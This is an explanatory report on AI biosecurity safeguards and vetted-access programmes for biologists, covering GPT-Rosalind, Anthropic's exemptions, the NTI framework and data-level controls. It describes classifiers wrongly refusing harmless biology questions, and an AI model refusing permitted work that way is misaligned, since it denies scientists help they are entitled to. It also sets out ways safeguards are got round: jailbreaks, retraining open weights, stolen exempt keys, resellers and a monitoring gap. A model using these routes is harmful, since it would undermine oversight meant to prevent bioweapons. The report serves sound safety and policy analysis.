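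Safeguards can refuse biologists often even when the overall refusal rate is low. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early prototype refused far too often and that an updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. The newer system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refuses 0.05% of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. But few exchanges concern biology. If 1% did and all the refusals fell on them, 5% of biology exchanges would be refused.

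The false-positive rate can be much higher for advanced questions. In Anthropic's 2025 test of rapid retraining, the rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions was 17.9% before the retraining and 21.5% afterwards. Fixing one vulnerability had made the classifier more likely to flag biology in general. Anthropic thought adding harmless advanced biology to the training data would probably correct this.

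Wrongful refusals, such as the newest Claude model's refusal of a harmless laboratory question in September 2026, waste working biologists' time and sometimes leave them with a weaker answer. The people most affected work in fields such as virology, whose ordinary vocabulary sets off the classifier, and they also have the most to gain from a capable model.

The main argument for vetted access is that a developer needs information from outside the conversation, such as confirmation of where a person works and what the work is for, to treat a vaccine researcher differently from an attacker.

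### Removing dangerous material before training

Developers can keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge by removing material from its training data, whereas refusals and classifiers leave that knowledge in the model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests of this approach on two biological AI tools. The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, left out viral proteins, and the model did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. The developers of Evo 2, which works with whole genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. Their model was poor at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function.

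If a model's weights are open, someone with the missing data can restore some of the lost ability. Several of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. It then became better at predicting the sequences of other human viruses that they had left out of this training, and at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Neither result shows that the model could design a working pathogen.

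General chatbots are harder to treat this way because the relevant facts are scattered through textbooks, papers and websites that also teach ordinary biology. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for fairly small language models. The models kept their general abilities and resisted a good deal of retraining on the missing subject, but they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Filtering would therefore be less effective against an attacker who already has the right papers and wants help understanding them, or whose chatbot can search the web.

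### Five levels for biological data

Because retraining requires data, Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict the most sensitive data before AI developers can get it. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), and a version of the proposal appeared in Science in February 2026. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls at a meeting marking 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering.

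The level depends on how much the data is expected to help an AI model predict or design dangerous viruses, and is unrelated to the biosafety level of the laboratory that produced the data.

| Level | Data covered | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions; monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs, limits on download rates and checks for unusual activity |
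| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, spread from animals to people and evasion of diagnostic tests, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity, hardware security keys and watermarks that help trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | Data on transmissibility, severity, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval for each use, and work inside a secure research environment |
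| BDL-4 | Data on variants with greater transmissibility, severity or immune evasion than known natural strains, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, and a secure environment with further identity checks and records |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, where they would send their code to the data and take away only results that had passed a check. England's OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study health records this way. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also stop researchers from taking away the weights of any model they trained there, since the weights might carry the dangerous ability.

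The proposal covers only newly created data. This is practical because nobody can recall data that is already public, and scientists keep access to material they use every day. But it leaves a large gap, since anyone could still, for example, repeat the retraining of Evo 2 with virus sequences that already exist. The rules would become more useful over time if new experiments produced much more revealing data than old ones. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing can save lives.

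The framework's ranking assumes that models need functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus does, to learn its most dangerous properties. This assumption may be wrong, and the paper acknowledges that several models already predict how well viruses function from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, the strictest controls will protect the wrong data, and the framework will need revision.

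The definitions are also vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier US policy for asking scientists whether a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated", but use the same phrase to define levels 1 to 4. They see the levels as a first draft and want an independent board to turn them into objective rules that specify virus families, types of data and quantities. Until then, two laboratories could put the same experiment at different levels.

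All four restricted levels concern viruses. Data on plant toxins and the bacterium that causes anthrax would be at level 0. This makes sense for a proposal aimed at pandemics, since anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, but the levels therefore cover only part of the biological weapons problem.

Scientists have reason to worry about delays. The US National Institutes of Health committees that decide who may use human genetic data can take months to answer a request, and their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. To prevent this, Bloomfield and colleagues propose guaranteed deadlines and an independent appeal. Secure environments with enough computing power for AI training would also be expensive, so they want Congress to fund a shared one for small laboratories. Even a well-run American system would achieve little if laboratories elsewhere published the same kind of data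 openly, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that every country with significant biological research would need similar rules.

### Models that anyone can download

Once someone downloads an open-weight model, the company's classifiers, monitoring and account bans no longer apply. Refusal training comes with the weights, but users can weaken it with further training. Removing sensitive data from the training set has a longer-lasting effect, which makes it more valuable for open models than for closed ones. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data needed to reverse the removal could make open release safer.

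The effect of restrictions on closed models depends partly on how far open models lag behind them. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI used an index of general ability to estimate that the lag was about three months on average. If the lag is still similar, withholding a new ability from the public delays its wider spread by a few months, unless the developers of open models withhold it too.

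The lag may be longer or shorter for weapon-related biology, which a general index does not measure separately. In the small September test, two open-weight models outscored Opus 5, the model that answers when Fable 5's classifiers block a request. On that one harmless question, a blocked user would have gotten a better answer from either of those free models, though Fable 5 is stronger than Opus 5. In August Anthropic said that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable anywhere else. If that is right, blocking those requests keeps those abilities from attackers, but only until an open model can provide them.

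## Vetted access: how approved researchers are chosen and what they receive

Under vetted access, the developer, or another organisation that hosts the model, checks applicants in advance and lifts some restrictions for those it approves. A thorough check has to answer three questions:

- Who is the person? An impostor may use a real scientist's name or login.
- Is the institution sound? A genuine scientist may work somewhere that lets staff share accounts and has nobody in charge of safety.
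- Does the project need the capability? A respected virologist may have work that an ordinary chatbot can handle.

AI developers have no settled equivalent of the security clearances and need-to-know rules that governments use to control access to secret documents. Existing programmes differ mainly in which vetting question they emphasise most.

### Four risk levels in the NTI framework

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that also works on biological threats, published a detailed proposal, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). It draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 people and a workshop, and does not cover general chatbots.

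In Carter and Butchello's framework, the access requirement depends on a tool's risk level, from 1 to 4, and on how much of the tool the user receives. They set a lower requirement for API access than for the full model (its code, training data and weights) because the host can oversee API access.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
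| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general model trained on many kinds of protein or genome sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus to evade existing immunity, and is unlikely to work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
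| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data on how variants function | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

The checks build on one another:

- For "identifiable, legitimate users", the host checks an email address or phone number automatically and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group, such as an institutional email address.
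- For users "with a reason to access the tool", the host also confirms their identity by phone, video call or government identification. It checks that they belong to the scientific community, for instance through their publications or their employer's mission, and that they have completed training on misuse if a course exists.
- For users "with a specific project", the host also verifies the project plans. It can ask for grant documents or evidence of institutional oversight, or contact a colleague who knows about the work.

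Every requirement depends on the risk level, so a wrong level undermines all the later checks. Carter and Butchello tell developers to consider how someone could misuse the tool, and to consider a higher level if the tool was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. They would prefer that developers assess the risk with biosecurity experts, but many developers have no access to such experts and would have to rate their own tools. A developer who wants many users has a reason to choose level 2 over level 3, because level 2 would open the API to everyone without any check.

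Licences are meant to limit what happens after a download. Recipients of a level 2 model may share it only with other legitimate users, and recipients of a level 3 or 4 model may not share it at all. A licence does not stop anyone from copying a file, so Carter and Butchello also suggest keeping the most sensitive weights on a protected system that prevents downloads.

### A virologist asks for a level 4 tool

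Suppose a university virologist wants a level 4 tool to study which changes in a virus might make a vaccine less effective. To get the full model, she registers with her university email address. The host checks her passport or speaks to her by video, looks up her publications and asks her to take the training course if there is one. She sends her grant documents, and the host may call a colleague to confirm her plans. Finally, she signs a licence that forbids her to pass the model on.

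If she only needs to use the tool through an API, she can skip the grant documents and the call to her colleague. The host knows who she is and that she is a working virologist, but it has not verified her project, so it monitors her use instead. If she makes an unusual number of queries or requests designs related to a high-risk pathogen, the host may contact her or refuse the request.

The listed practices are less strict than this tier's name suggests. They mostly establish the user's identity and professional standing, and the host needs "a reasonable explanation" only if the other evidence is not reassuring. A virologist with a good publication record could therefore use a level 4 tool without anyone asking why they wanted it.

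This could be a fair trade if monitoring reliably caught suspicious use, but Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many oversight methods are underdeveloped. They also say that companies selling synthetic DNA often go further than any level of the framework by asking for a biosafety officer's signed approval before a high-risk order. The practices are only guidance, so a host can also ask API users for project documents, and probably should for a level 4 tool, at least until monitoring improves.

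### Who can use GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's vetting focuses mainly on the institution. Its older program, described in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and its planned use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponization or other acute risks, and it monitors for abuse. The public description does not define the boundary between permitted and blocked answers.

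In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a separate series of models for biology and drug discovery. It at first limited access to qualified enterprise customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). In June the company opened access to eligible organisations worldwide and began offering a managed workspace to those without an enterprise account (*Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*).

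OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for the preview period, set criteria that were mostly about how an organisation runs itself. An applicant organisation had to conduct legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have ways to report misconduct and prevent misuse by insiders, name someone accountable for safety, and limit access to people with an approved need. The person who submitted the form had to pass a government ID check.

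OpenAI largely lets approved organisations choose their own users. Under its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026), they must limit access to authorised people with a legitimate need and remove anyone who no longer has one. This is practical because an employer knows its staff better than OpenAI does, but a careless employer can let in someone OpenAI would have turned down.

By late November there were two tiers of access, Discovery and Research, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery is for everyday work, such as reviewing literature, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology and includes the newest model. Discovery users have stricter monitoring and their own safeguards, and an organisation that wants to move up to Research needs another review. Both tiers are for internal work only, so a customer may not build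 the model into a product for outsiders.

University laboratories in the United States can apply through their lead scientist under a separate academic plan. According to the Russian-language article *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026), the plan provides up to 30 free seats for up to 12 months but no API access. Approval covers only one laboratory, so a university email address does not give other researchers at the same institution access.

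### What approval unlocks

Approved users of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 mainly gained a model that OpenAI had trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI also left out the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its widely available models, and it describes trusted access as the primary safeguard. The model was only somewhat better than the public GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own tests, scoring 27.5% against 25.1% in medicinal chemistry and 63.2% against 55.8% on real laboratory protocols.

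The next version, GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October, has the same weights as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, and no extra training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, it refused 9.4% of questions and Astra refused 29.2%. It answered 78.3% correctly and Astra 63.3%, with refusals not counted as correct. Since the weights are identical, most of that 15-point difference probably comes from what OpenAI permits the model to say. A good enough jailbreak of the public model could therefore give someone much the same answers without any vetting.

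GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused only 1.8% of the same questions. Approved researchers who switch to the newer model may therefore get more refusals, though OpenAI lets existing Research-tier customers keep using the older one.

Some requests remain off limits to everyone. OpenAI trains these models to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) also rules out help with dangerous gain-of-function research, as defined by a US executive order, in the company's biodefence work. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities. The 2011 experiments that made H5N1 flu spread between ferrets would probably be excluded, even though they were meant to help prepare for a pandemic.

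For the June model, OpenAI looked for misuse using automated classifiers, account-level or organisation-level warning signs, information from customers and, where available, specialist review. It can ask a customer for an explanation, or narrow or withdraw the customer's access. Without real-time blocking, monitoring may catch a harmful exchange only after the user has the answer. How much OpenAI can review also depends on how the customer has set up the service, and the company does not publish the thresholds that trigger a review. Infobae reports that customers using GPT-Rosalind-6 must have a qualified person review the model's output before it informs an experiment, a publication or an important decision.

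OpenAI is stricter than the NTI framework in asking each organisation for a credible use case even though every user has only the equivalent of API access, since GPT-Rosalind's weights stay with the company. However, OpenAI knows less about individual users than an NTI-style host would.

### Rosalind Biodefense and government users

In May 2026 OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense, which gives developers of defensive tools free use of GPT-Rosalind through the API. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says qualified applicants anywhere may apply. One early participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences, including new designs that match no known pathogen.

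Applicants to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* describe a particular project, the people involved, the budget, the biosecurity precautions and how they will share the results. This application puts more weight on the project than the ordinary one does. OpenAI prefers projects that spread their results as widely as possible, but a detailed study of a biological threat may be unsuitable for wide release. Applicants have to address responsible use, but the form has no rule for deciding which results to withhold.

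The May announcement also opened a route for selected US government and allied bodies with approved missions in public health or biodefence. OpenAI named three institutions in this part of its plan:

- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the weapons laboratory that ran the Nth Country Experiment, is examining how AI can help to design and evaluate possible medical countermeasures.
- Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to add GPT-Rosalind to a system that screens mutant enzymes, partly for treatments and partly to characterise new biological threats.
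- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to produce vaccines against new epidemic threats within 100 days.

The work at Johns Hopkins shows why a list of forbidden subjects is not enough for this kind of user, because a scientist who characterises a threat needs some of the same information as someone who wants to create one. OpenAI therefore has to judge the purpose of the work. It says it keeps government projects within bounded missions and expects experts to review the results.

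### Anthropic's exemptions

Anthropic exempts some users from its real-time classifiers where a legitimate business need requires it, after staff vet their cases by hand. In February 2026 it disclosed that one major life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and that other exemptions covered a few hundred people, not counting cleared government users.

Until November 2025, a large organisation could receive an exemption for all its staff. Anthropic now reviews the organisation's security as a whole but limits exemptions to employees who demonstrably need them. It also now considers whether the organisation's activities, or its plans for Claude, could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. Anthropic redacted part of the criteria for public safety reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are.

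Anthropic did not publish a list of subjects that remain blocked for exempt users, or a full account of how it monitors those users. It said its contractors look in particular for markets for access keys stolen from exempt organisations. These keys are valuable because they let a thief get past the classifiers without a jailbreak.

Government users get access differently, through Claude Gov, which runs on isolated Secret and Top Secret networks. Anthropic is willing to serve any number of authorised users there without classifiers. These users have all passed a background investigation and work from approved locations, so they and their institutions have had far more scrutiny than most companies could arrange. But millions of Americans hold such clearances, and Anthropic's published account includes no separate need-to-know requirement for advanced biology. Unless the agency adds its own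 limits, an analyst who studies foreign shipping could qualify as easily as a biodefence scientist.

The February figures predate the Mythos models, which have their own verification programme.

### Biological tools from Google DeepMind and CEPI

Google DeepMind offers AlphaFold 3 to anyone through an API. Users who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can also download the weights, according to Carter and Butchello. This matches the NTI rule for a level 2 tool, where everyone may use the API but only identifiable users may have the full model. The match does not show that Google DeepMind considers AlphaFold 3 a low biological risk, because refusing the weights to commercial users also protects a business interest, and a drug company is not obviously more dangerous than a university. The arrangement is also little evidence of how the company chooses which biologists get fuller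 answers from its general chatbots.

Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science announced tiered access to the sensitive data and tools behind a study in Science, which tested whether AI-designed sequences could get past the screening of DNA orders. The general findings are public, and scientists with a good reason can apply for the rest. Officials could not arrange this kind of access for the H5N1 papers in 2012.

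CEPI is building its own platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, to bring together data and AI tools for every stage of vaccine development. *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, by Carter and Olsen, lists researchers, public health officials, vaccine manufacturers and the people who supply data and tools among the planned users. Those who want riskier capabilities will go through stricter verification, and users with full access will sign legal agreements. CEPI also plans to use an autonomous AI agent to monitor the system and flag possible dangers. The same access tiers will protect clinical records, human genome data and trade secrets.

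The platform has much in common with the NTI framework, but the similarity is not independent support for the framework, because Carter co-wrote it and advises CEPI. Technical development has just begun, so nobody yet knows how well the checks will work or how long they will take. Speed will matter because a vaccine team that joins during an outbreak cannot wait weeks for approval.

CEPI wants clear, objective criteria set in advance. Participants at its meetings also said that decisions about whom to trust should depend on context, partly to avoid excluding scientists at less well-known institutions. These aims conflict because a fixed rule, such as a minimum number of publications, is quick and predictable but can exclude a good laboratory, while flexible judgement is slower and harder to challenge. CEPI has not published an appeals procedure and is still developing its governance arrangements.

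### When an application fails

None of the company programmes' public descriptions includes a formal appeal to someone independent of the original decision. A rejected GPT-Rosalind applicant should follow the instructions in the decision notice or contact customer support, and OpenAI warns that reapplying does not guarantee approval. Unsuccessful applicants to Rosalind Biodefense can submit a revised proposal, but OpenAI says it receives too many applications to give detailed feedback. The descriptions of OpenAI's Special Access Program and Anthropic's exemptions do not mention appeals. Carter and Butchello want hosts to apply transparent criteria consistently, but they do not propose an appeal.

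Companies have a security reason to keep some explanations short, since a detailed one could help an impostor write a better application. But a company could say which of the three questions caused the problem without revealing how it checks the answer. A scientist would then know whether to send better identification, ask the university to improve its security or explain the project more clearly. The proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels, by contrast, includes an independent appeal.

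Public descriptions of these programmes also leave out how many applicants the companies reject and how often they later withdraw access. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether a programme is careful, lax or slow.

### Chemistry, radiological and nuclear work

These programmes focus mainly on biology because it worries developers most. Anthropic reasons that a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. That is a good reason to deal with biology first, but classifiers can also block chemists whose legitimate work resembles weapon-making, such as those developing antidotes to nerve agents.

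Some chemists can use the biology programmes. GPT-Rosalind supports medicinal chemistry, and Anthropic's exemptions apply to classifiers that cover chemical as well as biological weapons. The NTI framework includes tools that design small molecules, and lists the invention of new toxins as a possible misuse, so it could apply to a drug-discovery model like the one that generated 40,000 toxic molecules in 2022. A chemist who works on industrial accidents or the destruction of old munitions fits less easily into a life-sciences programme.

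Vetted access would do less for radiological and nuclear work. A radiological attacker's main obstacle is getting a strong source, and vetting who receives better advice would not address that. In the nuclear field, a company's checks cannot entitle a physicist to see Restricted Data, and cleared weapons scientists already have AI models on classified networks. Reactor engineers and hospital physicists work mostly with unclassified knowledge, so accurate classifiers would help them more than a special programme.

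## What vetting can and cannot establish about a person

Vetting is meant to establish an applicant's identity, institutional standing, competence (whether they have the training to use the requested capability) and intent (what they plan to do with it).

A developer can check an applicant's identity, competence and standing against records made by someone else, such as a passport, a publication list or an employer's staff register. Applicants can forge papers, but a phone call to the employer will often expose the forgery. No similar record exists for intent, so the developer has to infer it from the stated project, past conduct and the opinions of colleagues. A trained scientist who means harm may have a sensible project and a clean past. A person's intentions can also change after approval.

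When Anthropic vets people for exemption from its classifiers, it examines the organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security, but intent is not among the listed criteria. Some programmes request grant documents, which come closer to showing intent, but these prove only that a project exists and cannot rule out a second, private one.

### Screening 10,000 applicants

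Malicious applicants are presumably rare, so most of the people refused by even good screening will be honest. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 5 of them are malicious. Screening that stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest would turn away about 500 honest people and four or five malicious ones.

- Honest applicants refused: 9,995 × 0.05 ≈ 500
- Malicious applicants refused, on average: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
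- Honest share of all refusals: 500 ÷ 504.5 ≈ 99%
- Malicious applicants approved, on average: 5 × 0.1 = 0.5
- Chance that at least one malicious applicant gets in: 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A refusal is very weak evidence that an applicant is malicious, because about 111 honest people are refused for every malicious one. Approval is stronger evidence of honesty, since malicious people make up one in 2,000 applicants but only about one in 19,000 approved users. Even so, the chance that at least one malicious applicant is approved is close to 50%.

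The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Malicious applicants approved, on average | Chance that at least one gets in | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 41% | 500 |
| Screening stops 99% of malicious applicants | 0.05 | 5% | 500 |
| Screening stops 50% of malicious applicants | 2.5 | 97% | 500 |
| 50 applicants are malicious | 5 | Over 99% | 500 |
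| Screening wrongly refuses 1% of honest applicants | 0.5 | 41% | 100 |
| Each malicious applicant can try three times | 1.4 | 79% | 500 |

The share of malicious applicants that screening stops matters a great deal, but no developer can measure it, because a malicious user who behaves carefully looks like any other customer. An average can also hide a failure to stop the most dangerous applicants. Suppose five malicious people apply. Four are impostors, whom screening stops 99% of the time, and the fifth is a genuine scientist, whom it stops only 5% of the time, the same rate at which it refuses honest scientists. Screening then stops 80% of malicious applicants on average, but there is a 95% chance that at least one gets in, and those who get in will nearly always include the scientist.

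These figures treat each application as independent. In practice, a single weakness, such as a type of forgery that staff fail to spot, could let in all the impostors. The example also counts approvals, not attacks. To carry out an attack, an approved user would still need materials, a place to work and enough skill.

### Impostors with false papers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and many states license companies to buy radioactive sources. To test how well officials detect impostors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has repeatedly applied for licenses using fake companies.

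Government Executive's *Undercover officials get license to buy dirty bomb materials* (2007) reports that GAO agents applied to the NRC under a bogus business name in October 2006 and obtained a licence. They then made a counterfeit version of it, and two suppliers agreed to ship to them. Los Angeles Times' *Dirty-bomb material bought in GAO sting* reports that nobody checked whether the company or the counterfeit licence was legitimate. The agents had posed as West Virginia businessmen. PBS NewsHour (2007) reported that they did not get a licence in Maryland, which does its own licensing and where officials said inspectors would have to visit the premises as part of a seven-month process.

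After the NRC tightened its procedures, GAO tried again. It submitted three applications under different company names in the first half of 2015, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. This time GAO also leased vacant space for each company. The checks worked in two cases and failed in the third. White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, wrote that GAO then altered the licence and placed orders with two companies that could have brought it twice the authorised quantity. The larger amount would have required extra security measures.

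A third investigation focused on forged licences. Starting in 2020, GAO set up five shell companies in four states and gave them websites, according to a later NRC account. Two American vendors accepted the orders and shipped radioactive material, according to Defense News' *Shell companies purchase radioactive materials, prompting push for nuclear licensing reform* (2022). GAO's full report includes photographs of the deliveries, taken in November 2021 and March 2022. GAO recommended that the NRC immediately require vendors to check this class of licence with the issuing authority. The lack of such a check had also helped the agents in 2007 and 2015.

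Three applications are too few to give a reliable success rate, and professional investigators may be better impostors than most criminals. Still, the tests suggest that identity and standing are easy to check, but only if the checker looks beyond the applicant's own papers. Site visits did that, and a call from the vendor to the regulator would too.

The tests also show that approving someone and later checking that the approval is real are separate steps. A careful decision does little good if a seller accepts an altered copy of the licence. In an AI programme, the equivalent is a stolen login or a shared account, and vetting the original account holder does not detect either.

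### Insiders with genuine credentials

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with a doctorate from a Belgian university, joined a Dutch engineering laboratory in 1972 with genuine credentials. The laboratory worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges, and Dutch officials cleared Khan for limited access. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. Later that year, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering his help and spent just over two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo translating German documents about an advanced centrifuge.

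Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with knowledge of centrifuge designs and suppliers. He became a leading figure in Pakistan's enrichment programme, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

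If Khan decided to help Pakistan only after the Indian test, as the timing suggests, the officials who cleared him in 1972 had no hostile plan to discover, and a better background investigation would not have helped. Restricting him to the work he was cleared for might have helped, since his visits to Almelo went beyond it. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and reported him. The laboratory moved Khan to less sensitive work in 1975, but he had already seen the documents by then.

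The anthrax letters of 2001 are a less certain case. Someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for years on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence institute in Maryland. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court weighed the evidence.

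A US National Academies committee reviewed the science behind the investigation at the FBI's request and concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Genetic tests were consistent with a link to a flask in Ivins's charge but did not prove that the spores came from it. The committee did not judge whether he was guilty, and the FBI's case also rested on other evidence, including his unusual night-time hours in the laboratory before the letters were posted.

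If the FBI is right, the person who mailed the 2001 anthrax letters was one of the most qualified anthrax researchers in the United States, and he helped investigators analyse the letters. In 2011, a panel made up mostly of psychiatric experts reviewed his medical records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance. But the panel was judging in hindsight, and many people with psychiatric histories harm nobody.

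The same investigation shows that officials can misjudge intent. For years the FBI suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The government settled his lawsuit in 2008 for about $5.8 million, and prosecutors cleared him. Basing laboratory access on official suspicion in 2002 would have kept Hatfill out and let Ivins keep working.

### Scientists whose purpose stayed unclear

AI companies now face the same problem with users they have never met. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons:

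- A grant application proposed making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute.
- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals.
- A customer of an account reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on poxvirus genes that disable immune defences. It took about an hour.
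- A researcher compiled an atlas of animal venoms to look for painkillers and other drugs. The same atlas could help someone design a paralysing agent.
- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme, and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm". All five projects had a plausible medical use. The poxvirus application, for example, was about weakening the virus, but knowing which genes let the virus disable the immune response is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that ability.

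The classifiers did not settle the matter either. They blocked the chikungunya requests and restricted the bird flu researcher to two weaker models, whose help Anthropic judged mostly clerical. But they let through the poxvirus application and most of the work on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed them mainly to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts after its models had already given much of this help, so the Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* is only partly right to report that the company chose to block the activity instead of waiting for certainty. In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the accounts because the users were in countries it does not serve.

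The strongest warning signs were that users disguised their locations or bought access through resellers. This shows that they knowingly broke Anthropic's rules, but a scientist who just wants a better model would also have reason to do this. Vague descriptions of a toxin are also ambiguous, because researchers hide details from rivals as well as from the police.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes all of them as potentially concerning, but Anthropic says most were ordinary civilian science and some had notable dual-use potential.

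People may answer honestly about the purpose of their work and still be wrong. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive science because their superiors had not told them what the programme was for, so an interviewer could have questioned them at length without detecting a lie.

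Anthropic concludes from the five cases that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities. The cases show that a classifier cannot separate good from bad purposes in such technical work, but they are weaker evidence that vetting could do so. Scientists with real expertise would pass checks of identity and competence, and some of those in the five cases worked in credible institutions. A programme would probably refuse them because of their country or their institute's military ties. That may be a sensible policy, but it is a judgement about a government or an employer, and it excludes honest colleagues along with anyone dangerous.

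The cases also show that an account can be only loosely tied to a person. The poxvirus request came through an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, its operator returned within days and later registered consumer subscriptions under new identities. The operator also rerouted the service's biology requests to other companies' more permissive models.

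### Contractors who escaped the process

Careful vetting is also of little use if other people can get the same access without it. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that a gap had let roughly 50,000 contractors use its models without biological classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026. That was about five times as many people as its deliberate exemptions outside government allowed.

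Outside vendors vetted the contractors. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even CB-1 threat actors, the less skilled of the two groups it plans for. The great majority of contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports a footnote in which Anthropic accepts that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026.

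The setting that disabled the classifiers had also disabled the record of their warnings, so Anthropic had to search the conversations directly. It had Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything the contractors had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses and no clearly concerning misuse.

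This is reassuring about crude misuse, but much less so about a careful attacker. Sonnet 5 could only flag questions that looked harmful, and the published accounts don't estimate how many harmful ones it missed. The treatment of red-teaming is a bigger weakness. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought a malicious person could have taken a red-teaming job, and someone in that job would have had a plausible excuse for asking dangerous questions. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378, each of the 378 had about an 8% chance of being read.

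Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it expects a weapon project to need help over a long period. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people averages about 2,660 each, so a contractor could have spread a long project over many short conversations. The reported review does not seem to have looked at each person's questions across conversations.

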